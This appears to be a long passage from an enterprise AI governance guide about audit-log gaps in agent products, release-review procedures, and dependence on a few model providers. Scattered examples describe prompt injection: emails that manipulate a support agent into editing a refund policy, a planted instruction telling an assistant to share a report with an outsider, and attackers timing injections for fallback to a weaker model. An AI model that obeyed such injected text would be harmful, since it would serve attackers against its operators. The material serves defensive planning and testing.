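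Other features are on by default. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, these include Cowork, its agent for office work, and the setting that lets employees choose a mode called "Automatically approve".

A provider can change an agent's behaviour without altering the customer's settings. In October 2025 Anthropic made Haiku 4.5 the default model for its Chrome agent. A company's list of permitted sites stayed the same, but any prompt injection tests it had run on the previous model no longer applied to the agent its employees were using.

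Some model changes at least cause visible errors. Several Claude models released since September reject requests that force the model to call a tool. Suppose a developer had used that option to make an agent look up the order before every refund. The quickest fix is to let the model decide whether to call a tool, but then the lookup is no longer guaranteed. The developer should move the lookup into the refund service instead.

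### The Claude Cowork audit gap

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for subscribers to Max, a plan for individuals. The agent could read, edit and create files in a folder the user chose. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) explained that the company was releasing the product early to learn how people would use it, and warned about deleted files and prompt injection. Business customers on the Team and Enterprise plans got the preview on 23 January.

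According to Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026), as archived in late March, Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which a customer's security team uses to retrieve records of how employees use Claude. Conversation histories stayed on employees' computers, where administrators could not manage or export them. Anthropic told companies that needed audit trails not to "enable Cowork for regulated workloads".

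But Cowork was on by default, and an owner could switch it off only for everyone at once. A company that missed the warning had an unlogged agent available to all its employees. Customers had no audit log to search for file thefts like the one PromptArmor demonstrated.

As an interim measure, customers could use OpenTelemetry to stream Cowork's usage, costs and tool activity to their own monitoring systems. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes an expanded version that also recorded which files Cowork read or changed, and whether each action was approved manually or automatically. These details would have helped an investigator considerably, but Anthropic said OpenTelemetry did not replace audit logging for compliance.

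On 9 April Anthropic made Cowork generally available and let Enterprise customers enable it for chosen groups, but the audit gap remained. In March MintMCP's *Claude Cowork Audit Logging Gap* (2026) had noted that Anthropic had published no date for closing it. MintMCP sells a partial remedy, so it has an interest in reporting the gap, but DataGrail, another company whose software uses the API, still listed Cowork as unsupported on its *Claude Compliance* page in July.

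Coverage arrived in August. The Compliance API began returning transcripts of web and mobile sessions on 3 August and of desktop sessions on 11 August, both in beta. It left beta for Cowork on 26 August. The lag for the desktop product depends on which dates a customer counts from and to:

| Counting from | Days to beta coverage, 11 August | Days to full release, 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| First release, 12 January | 211 | 226 |
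| Team and Enterprise preview, 23 January | 200 | 215 |
| General availability, 9 April | 124 | 139 |

For an Enterprise customer that accepts beta software, 200 days is the fairest figure for the lag. Anthropic began releasing the web and mobile versions on 7 July, starting with the Max plan, so the lag for those versions was at most 27 days.

According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, the API is available only on Enterprise plans and the platform for developers. Team customers still lack it, and their lag had reached 316 days on 5 December. Developers who build their own agents on the platform get records of administrative events but not of prompts and responses, which they have to log in their own harness.

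### What the new records still leave out

Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* listed several exclusions from the August beta, and Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reported others. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes the situation in November.

| Sessions | August beta | November |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the web | Excluded | Excluded |
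| Claude Code through a developer's API key, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry | Excluded | Excluded |
| Customers with zero data retention | Excluded | Excluded |
| Customers set up for HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Nothing returned | Cowork and Claude Code, kept for 30 days |
| Customers who manage their own encryption keys | Listed, but without content | Content returned |
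| Claude in Chrome | Excluded | Covered since 18 September, initially in beta |

An empty transcript is more dangerous than a missing one because a reviewer who only counts sessions will conclude that logging works.

The API also omits any session that ended before recording began for that customer. A company that turned recording on in September, after discovering that data had leaked in May, would have no transcript from May. Anthropic's *Visibility*, part of a training course, advises customers to turn recording on before anyone gets access. Only the organisation's Primary Owner can do so.

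The transcripts show what passed between the user's computer and Anthropic's servers, but not what happened only on the computer. Passwords aren't masked, and Anthropic keeps the transcripts for six years unless the customer sets another period. Administrators can't delete individual desktop sessions. The distributor should choose a retention period before switching on the API. Otherwise, it could keep customers' details for six years in a log it meant to keep for six months.

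Anthropic records the desktop sessions on its own servers as requests arrive, without installing anything on the computer. Cowork's local storage was therefore probably not the main reason for the 200-day delay, which Anthropic hasn't explained.

### Other products

The table compares other releases. "Lag" counts to the first preview or beta of the missing control.

| Product | Release | Missing control | Date supplied | Lag |
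|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 28 August 2023 | Compliance API | 18 July 2024 | 325 days |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 1 November 2023 | DLP check on typed prompts | In preview by April 2026 | Up to 29 months |
| ChatGPT Atlas | October 2025 | Compliance logs; security certification | Neither by July 2026 | At least eight months |
| Claude in Chrome, for business plans | 18 December 2025 | Session transcripts | 18 September 2026 | 274 days |
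| Chrome's auto browse, for Workspace | April 2026 | Separate limit on sites the agent may only read | Unknown | Unknown |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Preview in the first half of 2026 | None; compliance logs came with the preview | At release | None |
| OpenAI's dots | 29 September 2026 | Compliance log coverage needs checking | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) gives the date for ChatGPT Enterprise's logs. The entry for workspace agents relies on a brief news item, *ChatGPT workspace agents launch for business teams*. If that item is right, a provider can supply logs with a preview when it chooses to. For Claude in Chrome, lists of allowed and blocked sites arrived on the same day as the business release, but transcripts took another nine months.

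These few cases show that a company shouldn't assume controls will lag new features by only a few weeks. They can't establish an industry average, because they cover different controls and because products with conspicuous gaps attract more attention.

### Atlas, dots and certification

Large customers often ask for SOC 2, an independent auditor's report on a service's controls, or for certification to ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. In July 2026, OpenAI stated that its Atlas browser was outside the scope of both and warned that its existing commitments to ChatGPT Enterprise customers did not apply to Atlas. The browser was off by default for Enterprise customers but on by default for customers on the smaller Business plan.

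Atlas, OpenAI's browser, closed in August, apparently without ever being added to the company's compliance coverage. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, covers eight enterprise products, including ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, but not Atlas. A buyer should ask whether the auditor has examined Atlas's agent functions in the products that took them over. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a past period, so it can't include features released after that period.

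OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post for dots, describes always-on agents that run on their own cloud computers and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. It also describes built-in protections, access permissions and approval of actions. The compliance list predates dots by two months, so it doesn't show whether they fall within an audited product.

On 2 December, 64 days after the launch, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that dots were "enabled by default on ChatGPT Enterprise". Invoices may not show their use yet, because billing starts only in January, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026). An Enterprise administrator should check the setting now and find out whether compliance logs record what a dot does in each connected app. If the logs don't, the administrator should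 switch dots off until they do.

Atlas was initially on by default for smaller businesses and off for large ones. Anthropic's cloud version of Cowork is likewise on by default for Team plans and off for Enterprise plans, so the customers least likely to have a security team get the riskier default. Dots are an exception to this pattern, so large companies can't assume that new features will be off by default.

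### The case for fast releases

Providers have a reasonable defence. Anthropic labelled Cowork a preview, described its risks at launch, told customers which work not to use it for, and let them turn it off. Early users also find problems that a provider's own testers miss.

Frequent releases bring new protections as well as new features. On 7 October, Anthropic limited one web tool for its hosted agents to addresses already in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. This makes it harder for a manipulated agent to hide stolen data in an invented address. New models can also be safer. Opus 5, released on 24 July, resisted browser attacks much better than Opus 4.8. A company that delayed every update by 90 days would have kept using Opus 4.8 until 22 October.

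The off switch is a weaker argument because it helps only customers who know about the feature, and some features don't have one. For example, administrators still can't switch off Cowork's projects separately. The distributor should install security fixes quickly, test new models promptly, and hold back only the changes that give an agent more access or less supervision.

### When reviews are too slow

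Security reviews that take too long can also create risk. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a report by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of the organisations apply reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. Some teams stop seeking approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it.

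Markovic also describes a survey of European businesses that Strand Partners carried out for AWS. Only 24% had a documented approach to responsible AI use, and 10% had a data governance strategy. Neither source is independent, because AWS sells AI services and benefits from faster approval. ISACA's poll on AI policies, by contrast, comes from a professional association. None of the three sources measured how far controls lag behind new features, but all suggest that many companies have no quick way to decide about a new feature.

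### A procedure for new features

The distributor can handle most releases in a few minutes each if it has settled the rules in advance.

1. **Start with new features off.** Administrators explicitly switch off each optional feature, and give employees roles that include only approved tools. If a feature has no switch, they decide whether to block the whole product or accept the risk.
2. **Watch releases and settings.** A named employee and a deputy read the providers' release notes every week. They need to read all of them. Anthropic announced Cowork in the notes for its apps, but announced the audit coverage in the notes for its developer platform. Software should also compare the current settings with last week's. Anthropic's *Compliance API* can supply the settings in force, which would reveal a changed default that nobody noticed in the notes.
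3. **Use a test group.** Five employees try the feature for two weeks with invented or low-risk data. Someone checks that their actions appear in the logs.
4. **Reserve full reviews for certain changes.** These are a new way to write, send or spend; a new source of data; a move to another place of execution, such as from a laptop to the cloud; and a weaker approval rule. A new button colour needs no meeting.
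5. **Repeat tests when the model changes.** The distributor runs its fixed set of prompt injection attacks and a sample of ordinary emails before the new model handles customers. If the provider switches models without notice, it runs them the same day.
6. **Put an expiry date on every exception.** When the date passes, software removes the permission unless the owner has renewed it.

An expiry date matters most when nobody knows how long a gap will last. Suppose the distributor had allowed Cowork on 23 January under a 60-day exception. The exception's owner would have had to decide whether to renew it on 24 March, 23 May and 22 July, all before desktop logs became available. Each time, they could have checked whether employees had started using Cowork for more sensitive work.

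The contract with the provider should support the procedure. The distributor could ask for 30 days' notice before the provider adds a write action, enables a feature by default or replaces a model, with an exception for urgent security fixes. It could also require that new agent features stay off in the distributor's account until the compliance logs cover them, and that the provider list the features its latest audit examined. A small distributor may not be able to negotiate any of these terms, in which case it should give more weight to a provider's existing defaults and logs when choosing a product.

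### A connector that gains a write action

Suppose the company behind the support agent's shared-drive connector adds three tools to create, edit and share files. The distributor's gateway compares the connector's tool definitions with its saved copies, withholds the three tools that have no match, and notifies the head of customer service, who owns the agent.

The support agent only reads the returns policy, so it doesn't need any of the three. The edit tool would be particularly dangerous because a malicious email could lead the agent to delete the policy's requirement for a photo of the damage, and the agent would then apply the altered policy to every later customer. The refund service's daily limit would still apply, but bad refunds would continue even if the attacker sent no more emails.

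The owner refuses the tools, which takes ten minutes. A tester then checks the second barrier, the connector's read-only credential. On a copy of the system, the tester bypasses the gateway and tries to edit the policy with that credential. The drive should reject the attempt. If it doesn't, someone may have approved wider permissions when the connector was updated, and an administrator has to remove them.

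On Wednesday the customer service team wants the assistant its employees use at their desks to save a weekly complaints report to the drive. The request is reasonable, but it requires only the create tool and access to one folder. The distributor blocks the edit and share tools for that team and gives the assistant a credential that can write only to that folder.

The assistant should also ask before each write. In Cowork, administrators can prevent employees from permanently approving connector tools, and this is the default. Read-only tools don't need approval, but Cowork relies on the connector to label them correctly. A create tool wrongly labelled as read-only could therefore run without approval. To check for this, the tester saves a file through the connector and confirms that the approval request appears.

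Five employees then use the tool for two weeks, with reports that contain no customer names, and save 20 files. The tester also has the assistant try to write to another folder, and plants an instruction in a document telling the assistant to share a report with an outsider. Both attempts fail. The drive's log shows all 20 files, but the provider's compliance log shows none.

The drive's log shows which files the assistant created, but not what it had read or why it created them. That gap is acceptable for a weekly count of cracked pumps, so the owner grants a 60-day exception for these reports only and asks the provider when its log will cover the tool. If the provider still has no date when the exception expires, employees go back to saving the report themselves.

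## Planning for dependence on a few model providers

Saving one report a week by hand is a small inconvenience, but doing the support agent's work that way would be much harder because the agent handles 1,000 emails a day. Its model and harness both run on one provider's servers, so the agent stops if that provider fails or cuts the distributor off.

### How concentrated the market is

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply most of the models that enterprises pay for, but estimates differ on who leads. The most recent figures come from Ramp, which handles card payments and invoices for businesses. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that 43.8% of US businesses in its data paid Anthropic in August 2026 and 39.8% paid OpenAI. The Decoder points out that Ramp counts how many companies pay a provider, not how much they spend. OpenAI was ahead in a March survey by Enterprise Technology Research,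 as summarised by SaaStr.

Two venture capital firms have published estimates of enterprise model use, and each ranks one of its own investments first. a16z, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies and put OpenAI's share of spending on models at about 56%. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic, ranked Anthropic first in enterprise usage. The investments are a reason for caution, but the estimates may also differ because the firms measured different things at different times.

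| Source | What it measures | OpenAI | Anthropic | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, August 2026 | US businesses on Ramp that pay the provider | 39.8% | 43.8% | Sells payment and expense services |
| Enterprise Technology Research, via SaaStr, March 2026 | About 500 respondents: use the model and plan to continue | 56% | 48% | Sells market research |
| a16z, forecast for 2026 | Expected share of spending at 100 large companies | 53% | 18% | Investor in OpenAI |
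| Menlo Ventures, via Dataconomy, mid-2025 | Share of enterprise usage | 25% | 32% | Investor in Anthropic |

The executives in a16z's survey also expected Google to receive 18% of their spending in 2026, according to The Decoder. That leaves 11% for all other providers combined.

Large companies seldom rely on a single provider. In a16z's survey, 81% used three or more model families in testing or production. Smaller companies may depend more on one provider. Kharazian found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that only 16% of businesses on Ramp paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, although the share had doubled in a year.

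Paying two providers doesn't necessarily give a company a fallback. According to a16z, OpenAI leads in customer support and Anthropic in software development. A company that uses OpenAI for support and Anthropic for software development would lose its support agent if OpenAI failed, unless it had prepared an Anthropic model to take over.

### What can go wrong

A provider can fail its customers in four ways, and a second provider doesn't help equally with all of them.

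| Event | Effect on the support agent | Does a second provider help? |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Emails wait for hours | Yes, unless the same fault affects both |
| Flaw or attack technique that works on many customers | The agent keeps working, but an attacker can manipulate it | Only if the attack fails against the other model |
| Break-in at the provider | Attackers may get customers' tokens and data | No, because another provider may hold a further copy |
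| Loss of access through a commercial or government decision | The agent stops for weeks or permanently | Yes, unless the decision covers both |

Outages are the most familiar risk of depending on a few model providers. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* noted frequent Claude outages in the spring of 2026. Providers can also fail at the same time. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude.

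Attack techniques often transfer from one model to another. One possible reason is the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found in several models. The prompt injections in Gray Swan's benchmark each worked on many models, though far better on some than on others. Gray Swan chose them because they transferred, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often ordinary attacks transfer.

The Salesloft Drift thefts show how a break-in at one supplier can expose hundreds of its customers. The clearest evidence about losing access to a supplier altogether comes from two disputes between Anthropic and the US government in 2026.

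### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected security partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code that demonstrated an attack.

The government learned of the report and issued an export control order on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

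Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, but if its claim is right, customers could not have predicted the withdrawal by comparing how dangerous the models were.

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after being unavailable there for 18 full days. Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was still limited to about 100 approved US organisations at that point.

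Fable 5 came back with a new safety filter, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. So a company that had tested its agent in the three days before the withdrawal had to test it again.

### What customers did

More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the government on 14 June asking it to lift the ban. Camille Stewart Gloster, a security adviser, said the halt would cut short companies' tests of the models for defence (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). In Britain, Al Carns MP said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026).

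The practical damage was probably limited. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* points out that Fable 5 had been live for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. The same order would have done much more harm if it had applied to a model that companies had used for a year.

Digital Today, summarising a CNBC report, describes renewed interest in models that companies can run themselves. Payment data show little sign of a move away from Anthropic, whose lead over OpenAI among Ramp's customers grew from about two percentage points in April to four in August. Ramp estimates that at most 3.6% of businesses used open-source models, a figure that counts every business paying for services that route requests to either open or closed models. Ramp's customers are mostly in the United States, so these figures are weak evidence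 about foreign companies, which had more reason to worry.

OpenAI might not have been a safe alternative for those companies. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Two American providers with separate servers, staff and owners can still depend on the decisions of one government.

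### The Pentagon's supply chain designation

The other dispute was over Anthropic's contract terms, which prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a term allowing all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most (by 2 September).

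The department relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August, a federal judge in California found one to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

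On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) argued that the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court does so, the designation that the ruling upheld remains in force.

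Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the restrictions cover the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. If the distributor sold pumps to the Navy, it might have to avoid using Claude for that contract while still using it to answer other customers.

These two cases call for different preparations. In June, customers had no warning and needed something that worked the same evening. The Pentagon's order allowed up to 180 days, which is enough time to move a few agents to another model but may be too short for a contractor that first has to find out where it uses Claude.

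### Dependence through other suppliers

A company can depend on a model provider it has never signed a contract with. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimates that more than half of enterprise AI spending went to applications in 2025, and many applications run on models from the same few providers. DXC, a large IT services company, has agreed to integrate Anthropic's Claude into systems used by banks and airlines, so a bank's list of AI suppliers might include DXC but not Anthropic.

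Cloud companies also resell models. In a16z's survey, 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in production, including through cloud providers, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race*. Buying through a cloud company can protect a customer from a fault in the model provider's own service, but it didn't help in June because Fable 5 also became unavailable on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic restored it there after restoring its own services.

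After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out how far they had integrated the models into their tools. The distributor can ask each software supplier which models its product uses, which cloud runs them, and what happens when a model is unavailable. It might find that employees' AI assistants use the same model as the support agent. An outage would then stop the agent and slow down the people who have to take over its emails.

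### The case for relying on a large provider

Concentration has security benefits because a large provider can afford specialists that a distributor can't. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards against hacking. Governments and outside companies spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also has, or says it is setting up, a team to watch for reported bypasses around the clock, and it invites outside researchers to submit what they find.

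A provider can also fix a flaw once for everyone, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. If each company had run its own copy, some would still be running the vulnerable version months later. Companies also benefit from the published attack success rates, since few could produce comparable tests for a model they ran themselves.

The same central control lets a bad change reach every customer at once, as when Fable 5's new filter began to flag more harmless requests. Large providers are also more attractive targets for attackers. For a small company, the benefits probably outweigh these risks in normal times, so it makes sense to plan for a provider's failure but not necessarily to avoid large providers.

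The main alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a company already has, and customers' emails can stay on the company's own servers. But the company has to buy or rent suitable hardware, keep the serving software up to date, supply its own filters for prompt injection and test each new version.

Someone also has to repair the system at night. Covering all 168 hours of a week with people who each work 40 takes at least 4.2 employees, before holidays. An on-call rota needs fewer people, but repairs are slower. The distributor would have its own outages instead of a provider's, and little reason to expect fewer. An open-weight model makes more sense for a company that already runs such hardware, or for one whose work must continue even if a foreign government cuts off its provider.

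### What a second provider does for availability

Suppose a provider is available 99.5% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so the provider is down for 0.005 × 8,760 = 43.8 hours. If a second provider is equally reliable and its failures are independent, both are down at once for 0.005² × 8,760 = 0.22 hours a year, or about 13 minutes.

If a tenth of each provider's downtime has a cause that takes down both, such as a fault in a shared cloud, these shared outages total 4.38 hours a year. The providers' separate outages, each 0.45% of the year, overlap by chance for another 0.0045² × 8,760 = 0.18 hours, or about 11 minutes. The total is about 4.6 hours, roughly 21 times the figure for independent providers.

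Nearly all the remaining downtime comes from the shared cause, so a third provider on the same cloud would prevent at most 11 minutes of downtime a year. A second provider on a different cloud and network would help much more. The two providers should also not share a sign-in service, because an outage there would make both unusable.

Switching also takes time. If the 43.8 hours consist of 20 outages and the distributor needs 15 minutes to notice each one and switch, it loses another five hours a year, which is more than it loses to the shared fault.

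These calculations don't cover an event like the June withdrawal. Its eighteen days, or 432 hours, equal about ten years of ordinary downtime at 99.5% availability. The company can't tell from a provider's past outages how likely such an event is, so it has to decide what it would do if one happened.

### What a second provider costs

Replacing the model in a working application usually takes much longer than editing a line of code, although many companies route requests through a gateway that lets engineers change models that way. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose companies had replaced the model in a working application during the past year, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13%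 described it as almost effortless.

At 45% of the companies that swapped models, performance fell and engineers had to rework the application, or the company went back to the old model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the storage company Box, told Marshall that engineers tailor their software to one model and a new one may behave differently. PayPal had to repeat its fine-tuning (extra training on its own examples) for each new model.

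These companies chose when to switch models. A company that has to switch in an emergency won't have weeks to spare, so a second model is a useful fallback only if the company has already adapted and tested its application for that model.

For the support agent, that means repeating the prompt injection test on the fallback model. Running the distributor's 36 scenarios 50 times each would take 3,600 attempts for two models instead of 1,800, and every later change to either model would require more tests. The fallback needs to be as hard to manipulate as the main model, because an attacker can keep sending the same email until an outage switches the agent to the weaker model.

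Models can also use tools differently. One might look up an order before every refund while another sometimes skips the lookup, or one might send the amount as a number and another as text. The refund service's limits apply to both models, so these differences shouldn't lead to larger refunds than the distributor allows, but they could still leave customers with wrong answers or failed requests.

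Adding a second provider reduces downtime from outages but increases the risk of stolen credentials, because that provider also needs credentials, connectors and customer data. If each provider had a 1% chance a year of a break-in that exposed its customers' tokens, using two would nearly double the chance of at least one such break-in, to 1.99%.

The distributor can avoid much of this by giving the fallback model less to do. It could receive one customer's email and order, then draft a reply for an employee to send. It wouldn't need tokens for refunds, the shared drive or the full customer database. Without them, a manipulated model couldn't pay anyone, though the distributor would still have to test whether the drafts mislead employees.

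### What financial regulators require

Financial companies in some countries already have to plan for losing a technology supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and similar companies since January 2025, requires them to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Before they sign a contract for an important function, they must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. They must also have tested plans for leaving that supplier, but DORA doesn't require them to have a second one.

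European supervisors can also designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. They published their first list, of 19 companies, in November 2025. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic, though some banks use these two companies' models through those clouds. A bank should check for a newer list.

Britain's critical third parties regime also places duties on suppliers, but only those the Treasury designates. Under rules that took effect in January 2025, financial regulators can require these suppliers to test their resilience and report serious incidents. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate AI and cloud providers that the financial sector depends on. A bank remains responsible for its own plans even if its supplier is designated.

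The Financial Stability Board coordinates regulators from the largest economies but can't make binding rules. In a November 2024 report on AI, it listed reliance on a few suppliers among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability, and called on authorities to monitor it more closely. A single bank's exit plan doesn't address that wider risk, because all the banks leaving one provider might try to move to the same alternative at the same time.

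### A fallback for the support agent

None of these rules applies to the distributor, but it would also benefit from a tested exit plan. Gartner recommends ranking the affected work by how critical it is, how independently the agent acts, how easily someone can undo its actions and how much the work depends on a particular model. It also warns companies to check a provider's automatic fallback before accepting it, and points out that some work should fall back to a person.

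People are the better fallback when the work can wait, when there is little of it, or when a mistake would be serious. Suppose a six-hour outage delays about 250 emails, and an employee needs four minutes to answer each one. Answering them all would take nearly 17 hours, but most can wait until the agent is working again, so employees need to answer only the urgent ones.

Over 18 days, the agent would have received 18,000 emails. Answering them by hand would take 1,200 hours, or about 67 hours a day, which is more than eight people's work. The distributor therefore needs a different plan for a long loss of access.

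| Task | Provider unavailable for hours | Provider unavailable for weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries, leaks and electrical faults | An employee answers, as usual | An employee answers, as usual |
| Delivery questions | Customers get an automatic notice of the delay | The second model drafts replies and employees send them |
| Refunds | Wait for the agent | Employees issue them directly through the refund service |
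| Refund reports | Wait for the agent | An employee runs the last approved script, which needs no model |

The automatic notice and the filter that finds urgent emails must both work without the provider. A simple search for words such as "injured", "leak" and "shock" would miss some cases, so an employee should also skim the subject lines during an outage.

To leave the provider permanently, the distributor needs its own copies of the agent's instructions, tool definitions, test attacks and logs. If these exist only in the provider's system, an outage could make them unavailable when the distributor needs them. The contract should say how long the provider will keep data available after access ends, when it will delete that data, and what happens if a government orders a suspension. Gartner expects that most existing contracts don't cover government-ordered suspensions. After leaving, the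 distributor should revoke the provider's tokens itself rather than rely on the provider to delete them.

The distributor also needs to rehearse the plan. One quiet morning a year, it can block the provider at its gateway and have employees work from the table for three hours, when about 125 emails would arrive. If the automatic notice doesn't go out, or nobody on duty knows how to issue a refund without the agent, the distributor can fix the problem that afternoon, while the provider is still available.
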